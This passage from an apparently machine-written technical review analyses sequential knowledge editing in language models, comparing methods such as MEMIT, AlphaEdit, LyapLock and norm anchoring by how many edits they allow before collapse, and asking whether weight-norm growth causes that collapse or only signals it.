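*Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* used this constraint for fine-tuning. A sequential editor could enforce it by measuring the accumulated update after every edit and scaling it down to norm δ whenever its norm exceeds δ. The norm of the matrix would then be at most ‖W_0‖ + δ, and the output for a key k would change by at most δ‖k‖, regardless of the number of edits.

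Under this guarantee, an edit that needs to move its output by more than δ‖k‖ must fail, even if it is the first. Smaller edits must together fit within the same ball. Suppose each edit needs an update of 0.1% of the original norm, the updates are mutually perpendicular, and δ is 5% of that norm. The ball then has room for (5/0.1)² = 2,500 complete edits.

Once the accumulated change reaches the edge of the ball, scaling back after each new edit shrinks all earlier edits slightly. An edit's remaining correction halves about every 3,500 subsequent edits. If the editor instead solved for 10,000 such edits at once, each could receive only half its correction. Per-edit limits avoid this trade-off only because they let the total change keep growing.

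A ball also limits change equally in every direction, even though changes along directions that ordinary text rarely activates do little harm. It would be better to limit how much the accumulated change alters the model's existing outputs.

### LyapLock's running budget

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, set a budget of this kind. (They are not the group behind *The Labyrinth and the Thread*.) Their preservation loss is

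PL(t) = ‖W_tK_0 − W_0K_0‖²

where the columns of K_0 are 100,000 keys from Wikipedia text. The comparison is always with the original outputs, so the loss includes the effects of every edit so far. LyapLock seeks the lowest average error on new edits over an unlimited run, subject to an average preservation loss of at most D.

An editor can't solve this problem directly because it doesn't know the future edits. Wang and colleagues use Lyapunov optimization, a technique from control theory that replaces a long-run constraint with a running tally of overspending. They call the tally a virtual queue:

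Z(t+1) = max[Z(t) + a(PL(t) − D) + b, Z_max]

The queue grows when the loss is over budget and shrinks when it is under. Despite its name, Z_max is a floor, because the formula takes the larger of the two values. With the published settings (a = 1/√D, b = 0, and Z starting at its floor of √D), the formula becomes simpler in terms of q = aZ:

q_{t+1} = max[q_t + PL(t)/D − 1, 1]

At each step, LyapLock chooses the weights that minimize

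EL(t) + BL(t) + q_t PL(t)

where EL is the squared error on the new edits and BL is the squared error on all earlier ones. So q_t is the weight on preserving old knowledge. For example, if the loss in four successive steps is 0.6, 1.5, 1.4 and 0.5 times the budget, q goes from 1 to 1, 1.5, 1.9 and 1.4. Overspending makes the next updates more conservative, and the pressure eases when the loss falls. Because q can't go below 1, a cheap early step earns no credit for later.

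The budget guarantee follows from adding up the changes in q. Each step raises q by at least PL(t)/D − 1, so after T steps

average PL ≤ D[1 + (q_{T+1} − 1)/T]

The average loss therefore stays within budget in the long run if q grows more slowly than the number of steps. Minimizing the weighted sum at each step helps meet this condition but doesn't guarantee it.

### LyapLock after 10,000 and 20,000 edits

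Wang and colleagues set D to 60 times the loss after one edit and wrote 10,000 facts in batches of 100. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B.

| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.4 | 48.8 | 51.5 | 0.0 |
| PRUNE | 50.1 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 54.6 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.6 | 62.0 | 53.0 | 87.2 |
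| LyapLock | 94.6 | 81.7 | 69.0 | 90.2 |

Efficacy averaged 94.4 with LyapLock and 82.5 with AlphaEdit across three models and both datasets. The gain was uneven, at only 2.3 points on GPT2-XL with CounterFact.

LyapLock kept the preservation loss within its threshold throughout. RECT, PRUNE and AlphaEdit slowed the accumulation but did not stop it. On Llama-3-8B, general abilities remained good after 20,000 edits with LyapLock, but with all the other methods they had fallen to almost zero by 10,000. However, the 20,000 facts were edited in batches of 100, so the test covered only 200 updates, which is too few to test a long-run guarantee well.

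The budget also protects some knowledge better than other knowledge. The loss on Wikipedia keys stayed within its limit, but locality on CounterFact fell from 89.7 in the unedited Llama-3-8B to 69.0, which means many facts about similar subjects changed.

Wang and colleagues also combined LyapLock with MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, which improved editing performance by an average of 9.76%. They report the average gain in general abilities as 32.63% in one place and 41.11% in another. The improvement with PRUNE and RECT suggests that a limit on the total provides a benefit that their trimming does not.

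It is less clear that the budget itself is responsible. For a single layer with fixed keys, the weights that minimize EL + BL + qPL don't depend on the current weights. Each LyapLock step therefore gives the same matrix as one batch calculation over all edits so far, with q as an adjustable weight on ordinary keys. Batch-equivalent editing already lasts for 10,000 edits when that weight is constant. The table doesn't include LyapLock's update with q fixed at 1, which would separate the effect of adjusting q from the effect of batch equivalence.

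### When edits outgrow the budget

The edits and the budget can conflict, as a one-entry matrix illustrates. Let W_0 = 1, let the only ordinary key be 1, and let every edit have a target output of 4 for that same key. With D = 1, the budget limits the output to at most 2. Without the queue, the output would approach 4 and the loss would approach 9.

Each new edit adds another term to BL, so the pull towards 4 grows with every step and q must grow with it, eventually by about 1.08 per step. The output settles near 2.44 and the loss near 2.08, so LyapLock's loss stays at about twice its budget indefinitely. The inequality above allows this because q grows in proportion to the number of steps.

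In this example, the queue reduces the ratio of the final loss to the budget to its cube root, so edits that would otherwise push the loss to 1,000 times the budget would still push it to 10 times. The queue therefore greatly reduces the loss but does not cap it. Real edits use many different keys and conflict less, which may be why the measured loss stayed within the threshold.

Limiting the accumulated change also weakens the edits. An output of 2.44 gives them only 48% of their intended correction. LyapLock solves for all edits together, so every edit in this example falls short by the same amount. With the fixed ball, scaling the accumulated change back after each edit would shrink the oldest edits the most.

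## How many more edits do the regularizers allow before collapse?

The designers of a regularizer usually choose the model, base editor and batch size for its tests. Comparisons that run several methods under one protocol are more informative, but the largest come from papers promoting competing methods. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* promotes NAS, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* promotes batch-equivalent editing, and the REVIVE and GEdit papers promote those methods.

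### Full streams of single edits

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu and colleagues wrote all 20,877 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B one at a time, and did the same with the 19,086 ZsRE facts. They used each method's official code and recommended settings, except that they took PRUNE from AlphaEdit's released code. PRUNE and RECT presumably act on MEMIT's updates. The paper's "NAS" row is AlphaEdit with norm anchoring.

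| Method | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 51.0 | 51.0 | 49.1 | 1.0 |
| PRUNE | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| RECT | 49.9 | 49.9 | 50.1 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 | 22.3 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 | 93.2 |

PRUNE and RECT eventually ruin the model, as MEMIT does. General abilities fell to nearly zero within about 4,000 edits with every method except NAS. With NAS, most abilities held steady to the end, though paraphrase detection declined noticeably. Locality still fell from 89.8 in the unedited model to 60.4, so NAS prevented collapse but not damage to related facts.

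The fair baseline for the last row is AlphaEdit alone, and how well it holds up over many edits depends on the model. Each cell below gives the score at the end of the edit stream, first without NAS and then with it.

| Model | CounterFact efficacy | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality | ZsRE efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66.3 / 98.0 | 58.8 / 82.7 | 50.0 / 60.4 | 22.3 / 93.2 |
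| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.6 / 90.4 | 58.4 / 55.1 | 69.0 / 73.2 | 97.3 / 96.8 |
| GPT-J | 62.7 / 98.7 | 54.6 / 90.7 | 54.7 / 60.8 | 86.1 / 92.1 |
| GPT2-XL | 73.9 / 91.7 | 58.2 / 73.2 | 54.2 / 56.8 | 43.6 / 58.5 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaEdit completes both streams without collapsing, even without NAS. Its overall CounterFact score is about 69, and NAS raises it only to about 70. On GPT2-XL, NAS helps but doesn't stop the decline. ZsRE efficacy with NAS fell from 72.4 after 10,000 single edits to 58.5 at the end of the stream.

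### Collapse points

Liu and colleagues measured the collapse point of four editors with and without NAS. They defined the collapse point as the first checkpoint with an overall CounterFact score of 60 or lower.

| Editor | Llama-3-8B, without NAS | Llama-3-8B, with NAS | GPT-J, without NAS | GPT-J, with NAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| PRUNE | 400 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
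| RECT | 400 | 1,400 | 2,800 | 4,800 |
| AlphaEdit | 4,000 | none by 20,877 | 17,000 | none by 20,877 |

(The paper gives AlphaEdit with NAS on Llama-3-8B as "over 21,000", but the stream ends at 20,877, so this can only mean that the model had not collapsed when the facts ran out.)

PRUNE does not increase the number of edits MEMIT can make before collapse on either model. RECT adds 1,200 edits on GPT-J and none on Llama-3-8B. A small gain could have gone undetected between checkpoints, but probably not a large one. In another run from the same study, MEMIT still scored 85.9 after 300 edits to Llama-3-8B, so collapse seems to occur between 300 and 400 edits.

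Liu and colleagues say that NAS delays collapse more than fourfold on average, but that figure is for Llama-3-8B. The average for GPT-J is about 1.7-fold. Both averages include an AlphaEdit run that never reached its collapse point and might have continued much longer.

The choice of base editor matters more than any of the regularizers. Replacing MEMIT with AlphaEdit allows about ten times as many edits before collapse on both models, while adding NAS to MEMIT allows 3.75 times as many on one and twice as many on the other. NAS also needs a good base editor to reach the end of the edit stream.

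A low score can mean that the edits were weak rather than that the model broke, so the threshold can be misleading, especially for regularizers. The unedited Llama-3-8B scores about 12 overall because it gives the old answers. By this definition, a model whose regularizer blocked every edit would count as collapsed at the first checkpoint, even though it was intact.

LyapLock comes close to this case. In the same study, it scored 37.4 for efficacy, 27.0 for generalization and 70.4 for locality after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B. Its overall score was 38, well below the threshold. But its locality was higher than the roughly 50 of a ruined model, and its fluency was 601, compared with 569 before editing and 244 for MEMIT at the end of its stream. The model seems to still work but not to have learned most of the edits.

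### Four post-hoc regularizers on AlphaEdit

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu and colleagues, the batch-equivalence group) tested RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE on the same base editor, AlphaEdit without its record of past keys. The group wrote CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B one at a time, changing layers 4 to 8, and varied the strength α of each regularizer from 0 (no effect) to 1 (no update).

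All four methods delayed collapse, but only by a few hundred edits, whereas Liu and colleagues note that an editor survives thousands of edits once it includes past keys. Editors without past keys typically last only a few hundred edits, though, so the regularizers may have roughly doubled the number of edits before collapse. Liu and colleagues also tested AlphaEdit with past keys and again reported a benefit of several hundred edits, which is a much smaller share of a run that already lasts thousands.

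A competitor ran this test, and its own theory predicts that the tested methods will fail. The regularization strengths are also hard to interpret. For RECT, α is the share of entries set to zero, so Gu and colleagues' recommendation to keep 40% means α = 0.6. The appendix, however, defines α for the experiment as the share of the weight matrix's singular directions removed from the update, starting with those that have the smallest singular values.

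SPHERE as published protects the directions with the largest singular values. If the experiment followed the appendix literally, it protected the wrong end of the spectrum. The wording may be a slip, since the appendix refers readers to the SPHERE paper for details. The appendix also doesn't explain how α translates into PRUNE's logarithm or AdaEdit's two cutoffs. The result for RECT is therefore easier to trust than the results for SPHERE, PRUNE and AdaEdit.

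### Do the gains come from writing weaker edits?

A longer run before collapse is of little use if the edits no longer work, and the strength tests suggest that the regularizers lengthen runs partly by weakening the edits. As Liu and colleagues raised the regularization strength α on AlphaEdit with past keys, locality improved but the success rate gradually fell.

A rough calculation shows how many more edits a model could survive if a regularizer only shrank the updates. Suppose the model collapses when its accumulated update reaches a certain norm, and the regularizer scales every update to 60% of its size. If all the updates point in the same direction, their norms add up, and the model survives 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many edits. If they are perpendicular to one another, their squared norms add up, and it survives 1/0.6², or about 2.8, times as many. An editor that lasted 400 edits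 would then last between about 670 and 1,110. Multiplying each update by 0.6 could therefore add a few hundred edits without targeting the part of the update that does the harm.

The same calculation gives a benchmark for RECT. Keeping 40% of the entries lowers an update's norm by only about 16%, under the bell-curve assumption used earlier. Simply shrinking each update by that much would move MEMIT's collapse point from 400 edits to between 480 and 570 on Llama-3-8B, and from 1,600 to between 1,900 and 2,270 on GPT-J. The measured collapse points with RECT are 400 and 2,800, so RECT did worse than this estimate on Llama-3-8B and better on GPT-J. If RECT reliably removed the harmful part of each edit, one would expect it to beat the estimate on both models. The estimate is rough because it ignores any feedback between the size of the matrix and the size of later updates.

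A better test would scale every update by a constant until its norm matched the regularized one, then compare both the number of edits before collapse and the success of each edit immediately after it is written. Neither study reports this control. Cai and Cao come closest, with a comparison at nearly equal norms that suggests direction matters. It is less certain whether the updates from RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE point in the right directions.

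Weaker edits probably do not explain most of NAS's gain. Single edits with NAS were about as strong as those without it, and on Llama-3-8B NAS raised all three CounterFact scores at the end of the stream. The exception is Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaEdit did not need NAS to avoid collapse. NAS lowered generalization there by 3.4 points and raised locality by 4.3, as slightly weaker edits would, but it also raised efficacy by 5.9.

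### Runs on real facts

The edits in CounterFact insert false statements, while most users would want to correct outdated ones. WikiBigEdit, a benchmark by Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), is closer to that use. It contains more than 500,000 question-answer pairs, in chronological order, drawn from changes between successive snapshots of Wikidata. For the NAS study, Liu and colleagues wrote 32,541 of these facts into model weights one at a time. An edit counts as successful if the new answer is the model's top prediction.

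| Method | Success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENCORE | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| ENCORE with NAS | 76.8 | 67.8 | 45.9 |
| LyapLock | 62.6 | 55.1 | 29.2 |
| LyapLock with NAS | 75.7 | 64.1 | 41.8 |
| AlphaEdit with NAS | 80.5 | 68.7 | 43.2 |

Without NAS, ENCORE lasted for about 25,000 single edits before it collapsed, though its final scores do not show this. LyapLock did not collapse. ENCORE's run is the strongest evidence that a regularizer can sustain many thousands of edits without protecting past keys, because the formula that ENCORE adapts from MEMIT has no term for earlier edits. The result also comes from a competitor with no reason to favor ENCORE. However, the test did not include plain MEMIT, so it is unclear how much of the endurance is due to ENCORE.

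A model can collapse sooner when edited with real facts than with counterfactual ones. Liu and colleagues also edited Llama-3-8B with two shorter sets of real facts, 1,266 recent ones (WikiRecent) and 306 biographical ones (WikiBio). MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT scored zero on every measure at the end of both sets. They had therefore failed within 306 edits on WikiBio, sooner than on CounterFact. AlphaEdit did not collapse on either set. Its efficacy was 95.1 on WikiRecent and 62.1 on WikiBio, and adding NAS raised these scores to 96.7 and 71.8.

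Thede and colleagues built a benchmark rather than an editor, so they had less at stake in the ranking. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* cites them for the claim that editors without past keys usually degrade after a few hundred edits. The GEdit paper, by the same group, cites them for the rapid collapse of existing methods after a few hundred updates. ENCORE is an exception, with 25,000 edits on facts from the same benchmark.

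### Why the studies disagree

The number of edits a method allows before collapse depends heavily on how many facts each update contains. In the NAS study, MEMIT collapsed on Llama-3-8B after 400 single edits. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, which used batches of 100 facts, it worked for about 1,000 facts and collapsed by 2,000. Batching therefore allowed several times more facts before collapse, but over at most 20 weight updates instead of 400.

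This difference resolves one apparent contradiction. REVIVE kept MEMIT working for 20,000 facts on Llama-3-8B, while RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit and SPHERE each let AlphaEdit make only a few hundred more edits before collapse. But REVIVE's 20,000 facts were written in 200 updates, while each edit in the other test was a separate update, so the few hundred extra edits were also a few hundred extra updates. REVIVE may still be better than the other four, but these results don't establish that, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* did not include REVIVE in its comparison.

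Batching also helps NAS, by an amount that varies with the model. The table gives ZsRE efficacy after 10,000 facts for AlphaEdit with NAS.

| Model | 1 fact per update | 500 facts per update |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.8 | 93.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.2 | 98.5 |
| GPT-J | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT2-XL | 72.4 | 97.1 |

The Qwen2.5-7B score of 72.2 is odd because the same method scored 96.8 on the same model after the full stream of 19,086 single edits. Something other than the number of edits must have differed between the two runs. The main results also list identical ZsRE scores for the editor UltraEdit on Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-J, to two decimal places on all three measures. This is almost certainly a copying error. Small differences in these tables therefore deserve little weight.

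Tuning and implementation can change a result greatly. The LyapLock paper reported an efficacy of 94.6 after 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, while the NAS study reported 37.4. The NAS study's appendix says it used the official configuration, but its main text says official settings for its main models were unavailable. For RLEdit, an editor that trains a small network to produce the updates, the NAS study reports a ZsRE efficacy of 81.6 after 19,086 single edits to Llama-3-8B. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports zero after 6,000 single edits to the instruction-tuned version of that model. By contrast, ENCORE's CounterFact scores in the NAS study give an overall score of 74.5 after 10,000 edits, close to the 73.7 that Gupta and colleagues reported.

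The two studies probably tested different versions of PRUNE. In the NAS study, an edit took 5.17 seconds with PRUNE and 5.20 with MEMIT, so PRUNE very likely did not decompose the matrices after every edit. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, PRUNE added more than four seconds per edit. If the NAS study applied PRUNE only at the end of a run or at checkpoints, MEMIT made nearly all the edits without PRUNE's restraint, which would explain why the two had the same collapse point. RECT's running times differ in the opposite direction, with three seconds added per edit in the NAS study and almost nothing in the other.

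The same editor can appear to fail or to partly work depending on the scoring rule. On CounterFact, *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* and the GEdit paper require the new answer to be the top prediction. The NAS study uses a looser rule there, under which ordinary fine-tuning reached an efficacy of 68.7 on Llama-3-8B at the end of the stream, slightly above AlphaEdit. On ZsRE, where the NAS study also requires the top prediction, fine-tuning scored 8.6.

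## Are large norms and condition numbers the cause of collapse or a sign of it?

The regularizers that clearly postpone collapse also tend to slow the growth of the edited matrix's norm. This could be because the growth damages the model, or because the growth and the damage have a common cause. In the second case, the norm and the condition number only indicate how far the damage has gone.

### Correlations with the number of edits

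The evidence on the condition number comes from an appendix to the PRUNE paper, where Ma and colleagues plot it next to scores on general tasks for ROME, MEMIT and MEND. They observe that steep changes in the two often coincide, but they don't calculate a correlation. For MEMIT and MEND, which change several matrices, the plots show the condition number of one picked at random.

The plots cover only LLaMA-2, but the paper also reports results for GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3. After 300 edits with MEMIT, GPT-2 XL's performance had barely changed, while that of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 had fallen to nearly zero. If a high condition number causes collapse, GPT-2 XL's condition number should have stayed much lower than theirs at that point, but Ma and colleagues don't report whether it did.

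Liu and colleagues (the NAS study) plot MEMIT's edit success against the norm ratio ‖W_n‖/‖W_0‖ for Llama-3 and GPT-J and give a Spearman correlation for each model. Spearman's coefficient compares only rankings. If the norm rises from each checkpoint to the next, ranking the checkpoints by norm is the same as ranking them by number of edits, so the coefficient measures only how edit success changes with the number of edits. For example, success rates of 98%, 95%, 80% and 52% at four successive checkpoints give a coefficient of −1 whether the norm grew by 1% or a hundredfold.

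Comparisons between editors are more informative because the norm and the number of edits don't have to rise together. In Cai and Cao's experiment on Mistral-7B, O-Edit+ scored 0.52 after 1,500 edits, when its accumulated update had a spectral norm of 361. Plain MEMIT scored 0.32 after 500 edits, with a norm of 168. O-Edit+ scored higher despite a larger update and three times as many edits, so the size of the update can't be the only thing that matters.

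### Rescaling the matrix without changing the model

A calculation for Llama models shows that neither a high norm nor a high condition number is harmful in itself. The feed-forward blocks in these models contain a third matrix, and the key is the entry-by-entry product of its outputs and those of the nonlinear function. Dividing all the weights in this third matrix by 10 makes every key 10 times shorter. Multiplying the edited matrix W by 10 compensates for this, so the norm of W is 10 times larger but the model behaves as before, apart from rounding.

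The same trick works on single entries of the key, where it also changes the condition number. Suppose W = [1 0; 0 1] and the key is (3, 4). Multiplying the first column of W by 100 and dividing the first entry of every key by 100 gives W = [100 0; 0 1] and the key (0.03, 4). The output is still (3, 4), but the condition number rises from 1 to 100.

Rescaling also leaves the effect of later edits unchanged. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the scaling factors, so that W becomes WD and each key k becomes D⁻¹k. MEMIT's formula then gives the update ΔW D instead of ΔW, which changes every output by the same amount as before. MEMIT should therefore collapse after the same number of edits on the original and rescaled models, however much their norms and condition numbers differ. The same holds for ROME when C comes from the model's own keys.

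Nobody rescales the weights in an ordinary run, so a growing norm can still be a useful warning. But a feed-forward matrix affects the rest of the model only through its outputs, so growth can do harm only by changing the outputs for keys that occur, now or in later edits. NAS fixes the lengths of the target outputs, which rescaling does not change. ENCORE's norm penalty, PRUNE's threshold and REVIVE's protected directions depend on the scaling, so they would work differently on two scalings of the same model.

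### Experiments that hold the norm down

Penalizing the norm and anchoring the target values both let models take more edits, which is the main evidence that norm growth has a causal role. MEMIT's failures on Llama-3-8B are further evidence. Plain MEMIT went from working well to collapse between 300 and 400 edits, whereas MEMIT with NAS got gradually worse and collapsed only at 1,500. Since anchoring made the decline gradual, the feedback between outputs and weights probably explains much of why plain MEMIT collapses so suddenly.

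The slower decline needs another explanation, because NAS had suppressed the growth of the norm. One candidate is that edits overwrite what the matrix already holds. With C = I and a key of length 1, an exact edit gives

W_new = W(I − kkᵀ) + v_new kᵀ

The first term erases what W stored along k, and the second writes the new target there. Suppose the keys point in random directions within a space of 500 dimensions and the anchor matches the typical length of the old outputs. Each edit then adds as much to the squared norm as it removes, on average, so the norm stays constant. But each edit also erases 1/500 of what remains of the original matrix in that space, measured by squared norm. About 45% remains after 400 edits and 5% after 1,500, and later edits erase earlier ones at the same rate. MEMIT protects ordinary keys, so it should overwrite more slowly, but a constant norm doesn't prevent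 the overwriting.

ENCORE's ablation suggests that collapse involves more than one kind of damage. The table shows Gupta and colleagues' results after 10,000 CounterFact edits. A low fluency score means repetitive text.

| Method | Llama-3-8B efficacy | Llama-3-8B fluency | Llama-2-7B efficacy | Llama-2-7B fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 373 | 81.0 | 443 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 561 | 88.4 | 542 |
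| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 367 | 90.9 | 540 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 524 | 92.6 | 560 |

On Llama-3-8B, the norm penalty restored most of the edits but did not improve fluency, while early stopping did roughly the opposite. The two measures can differ because a model can pass CounterFact's loose efficacy test and still produce repetitive text. If a large norm were the whole cause of collapse, the penalty should have restored both the edits and fluency. But on Llama-2-7B the penalty improved fluency as much as early stopping did, so the evidence for two separate mechanisms is thin, with one result on one model.

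PRUNE is a similar case. When Ma and colleagues applied it once at the end of a run of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, efficacy fell from 99 after 100 edits to 56.8 after 500, but locality hardly changed (74.1 and 72.3). Restraining the large singular values left unrelated facts mostly intact while many of the edits failed.

### Growth as an effect of something else

Some methods reduce norm growth without limiting the norm directly. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* reports that the norm of an edited GPT-J matrix grew far less when REVIVE protected the dominant singular directions. Wang and colleagues found that PRUNE had almost nothing to trim once MEMIT accounted for past keys. Both results suggest that the growth results from a flaw in how the editor computes its updates.

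Even so, ignoring earlier edits could cause the growth, and the growth could then cause most of the damage. That would explain why fixing the editor and limiting the norm both help. To show that growth is only a sign, an experiment would have to stop the growth and still get the usual collapse, or allow the growth and get no collapse. MEMIT with NAS partly meets the first condition, since the model still fails, but much later.

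The order of events doesn't show whether changes in singular directions cause collapse either. In the REVIVE paper's test of MEMIT, performance fell before the combined measure of the dominant directions did, the opposite of what we'd expect if changes in those directions caused the fall. However, individual directions had been turning gradually, so a smaller change that this measure misses might have come first.

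### Models ruined by one edit

A single disabling edit with ROME could ruin a model without any accumulation of edits. *Rebuilding ROME* and Yang and colleagues traced this to a mix-up of two keys in the released code. The bug is now mostly of historical interest, but it shows how limiting the norm can remove a symptom without fixing its cause.

If k̄ is the averaged key that ROME's method calls for and k° is the key from the bare prompt, the faulty code computed:

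ΔW = (v_new − Wk°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

If the same key were used throughout, the denominator would be positive for any nonzero key. Mixing two keys can make it close to zero or negative when the subject comes first in the prompt. In that case, k̄ comes from later positions, while the other key comes from the first position, where language models produce unusual activations.

For example, let C = I, W = [2 0; 0 1], k̄ = (1, 0), k° = (0.01, 1) and v_new = (0, 3). The denominator in the faulty formula is 0.01.

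| Update | Norm of the update | Output for k̄ | Output for k° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed keys | 200 | (0, 200) | (0, 3) |
| Mixed keys, capped at 3.6 | 3.6 | (1.96, 3.61) | (0.02, 1.04) |
| k̄ throughout | 3.6 | (0, 3) | (0, 1.03) |

With mixed keys, the edit reaches its target on the bare prompt, so it could pass an efficacy test there. In other contexts, the same subject produces an output of length 200, which can outweigh the contributions of the rest of the model. The cap prevents this, but then neither key produces the target. An experimenter would see a working model with one failed edit, and might conclude that the fact was hard to edit.

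Using k̄ throughout gives the right output when other text precedes the subject. It still fails on the bare prompt, because k° is very different from k̄. Yang and colleagues therefore also put text in front of the prompt when they test the edit.

The oversized update helped cause the collapse here, since scaling it down would have prevented it, but the update was oversized because of a wrong denominator. A norm limit that prevents collapse after thousands of edits could likewise be acting on an intermediate step rather than the original cause.

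Later results show little sign of the problem in newer editors. In the NAS study's 1,000 single MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, locality averaged 88.7, compared with 89.8 for the unedited model on the full dataset, so at most about 3% of those edits could have pushed locality down to the chance level of 50. But ROME's accuracy on MQuAKE in the same study was 3.3% after only 100 edits, compared with 14.5% for MEMIT. Liu and colleagues used official implementations, so the old inconsistency may have contributed to ROME's low accuracy.

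### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary the norm, the singular directions and the drift in the model's internal representations separately while holding edit success constant. One could, for example, write 500 facts into one layer of Llama-3-8B and then make several altered copies of the edited matrix.

The alterations must not affect the edits. If each edit prompt has 10 tokens, the 500 prompts produce at most 5,000 keys at that layer. Let K contain these keys as columns, and assume that they are independent. For any matrix E, the change

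E(I − K(KᵀK)⁻¹Kᵀ)

leaves the outputs for all of them exactly as they were, so the model gives the same answers to the edit prompts. The matrix has 14,336 input directions, so at least 9,336 remain in which to make changes.

| Copy | Change to the matrix | Norm | Leading singular directions | Drift on other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | Same | Same | None |
| Larger | Many small additions along rarely used key directions | Up 25% | Nearly the same | Small |
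| Rotated | One large addition along a rarely used key direction | Up 25% | New leading direction | Small |
| Drifted | Small additions along heavily used key directions | Nearly the same | Nearly the same | Large |

The increase in the norm has to be modest, because additions large enough to multiply it would probably also replace the leading directions. The experimenter would test each copy on general tasks, then continue editing all four with the same facts and the same editor. The continued editing is the more important test of the norm, because the larger copy starts with almost the same outputs as the control and can only do worse through later edits. If the larger copy collapses sooner than the control, the norm contributes to collapse. If the rotated copy collapses sooner than the larger one, which has the same norm, the leading directions matter too. If only the drifted copy does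 worse than the control, the norm and the directions are probably only signs of collapse. Each copy would need several random versions, because single runs can collapse at somewhat different points.

No published study appears to have varied all three, but some have varied part of the set. In the REVIVE paper's noise test, the damage depended on which directions the noise changed, even at equal Frobenius norm. But the test added noise to an unedited model, so it can't show how such changes affect later edits. Cai and Cao compared editors at nearly equal spectral norms during real editing, and O-Edit+ did better. But O-Edit+ also protects the model's behavior on Wikipedia text, so its advantage could come from less drift.

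Liu and colleagues measured drift in the edited layer's outputs after 100 and 500 edits, well before MEMIT with NAS collapsed. NAS reduced both the drift and the norm, so these measurements can't separate their effects. Repeating the measurement at the later collapse would take little work. If the representations had moved far from their original positions while the norm stayed nearly flat, drift would better explain that collapse.
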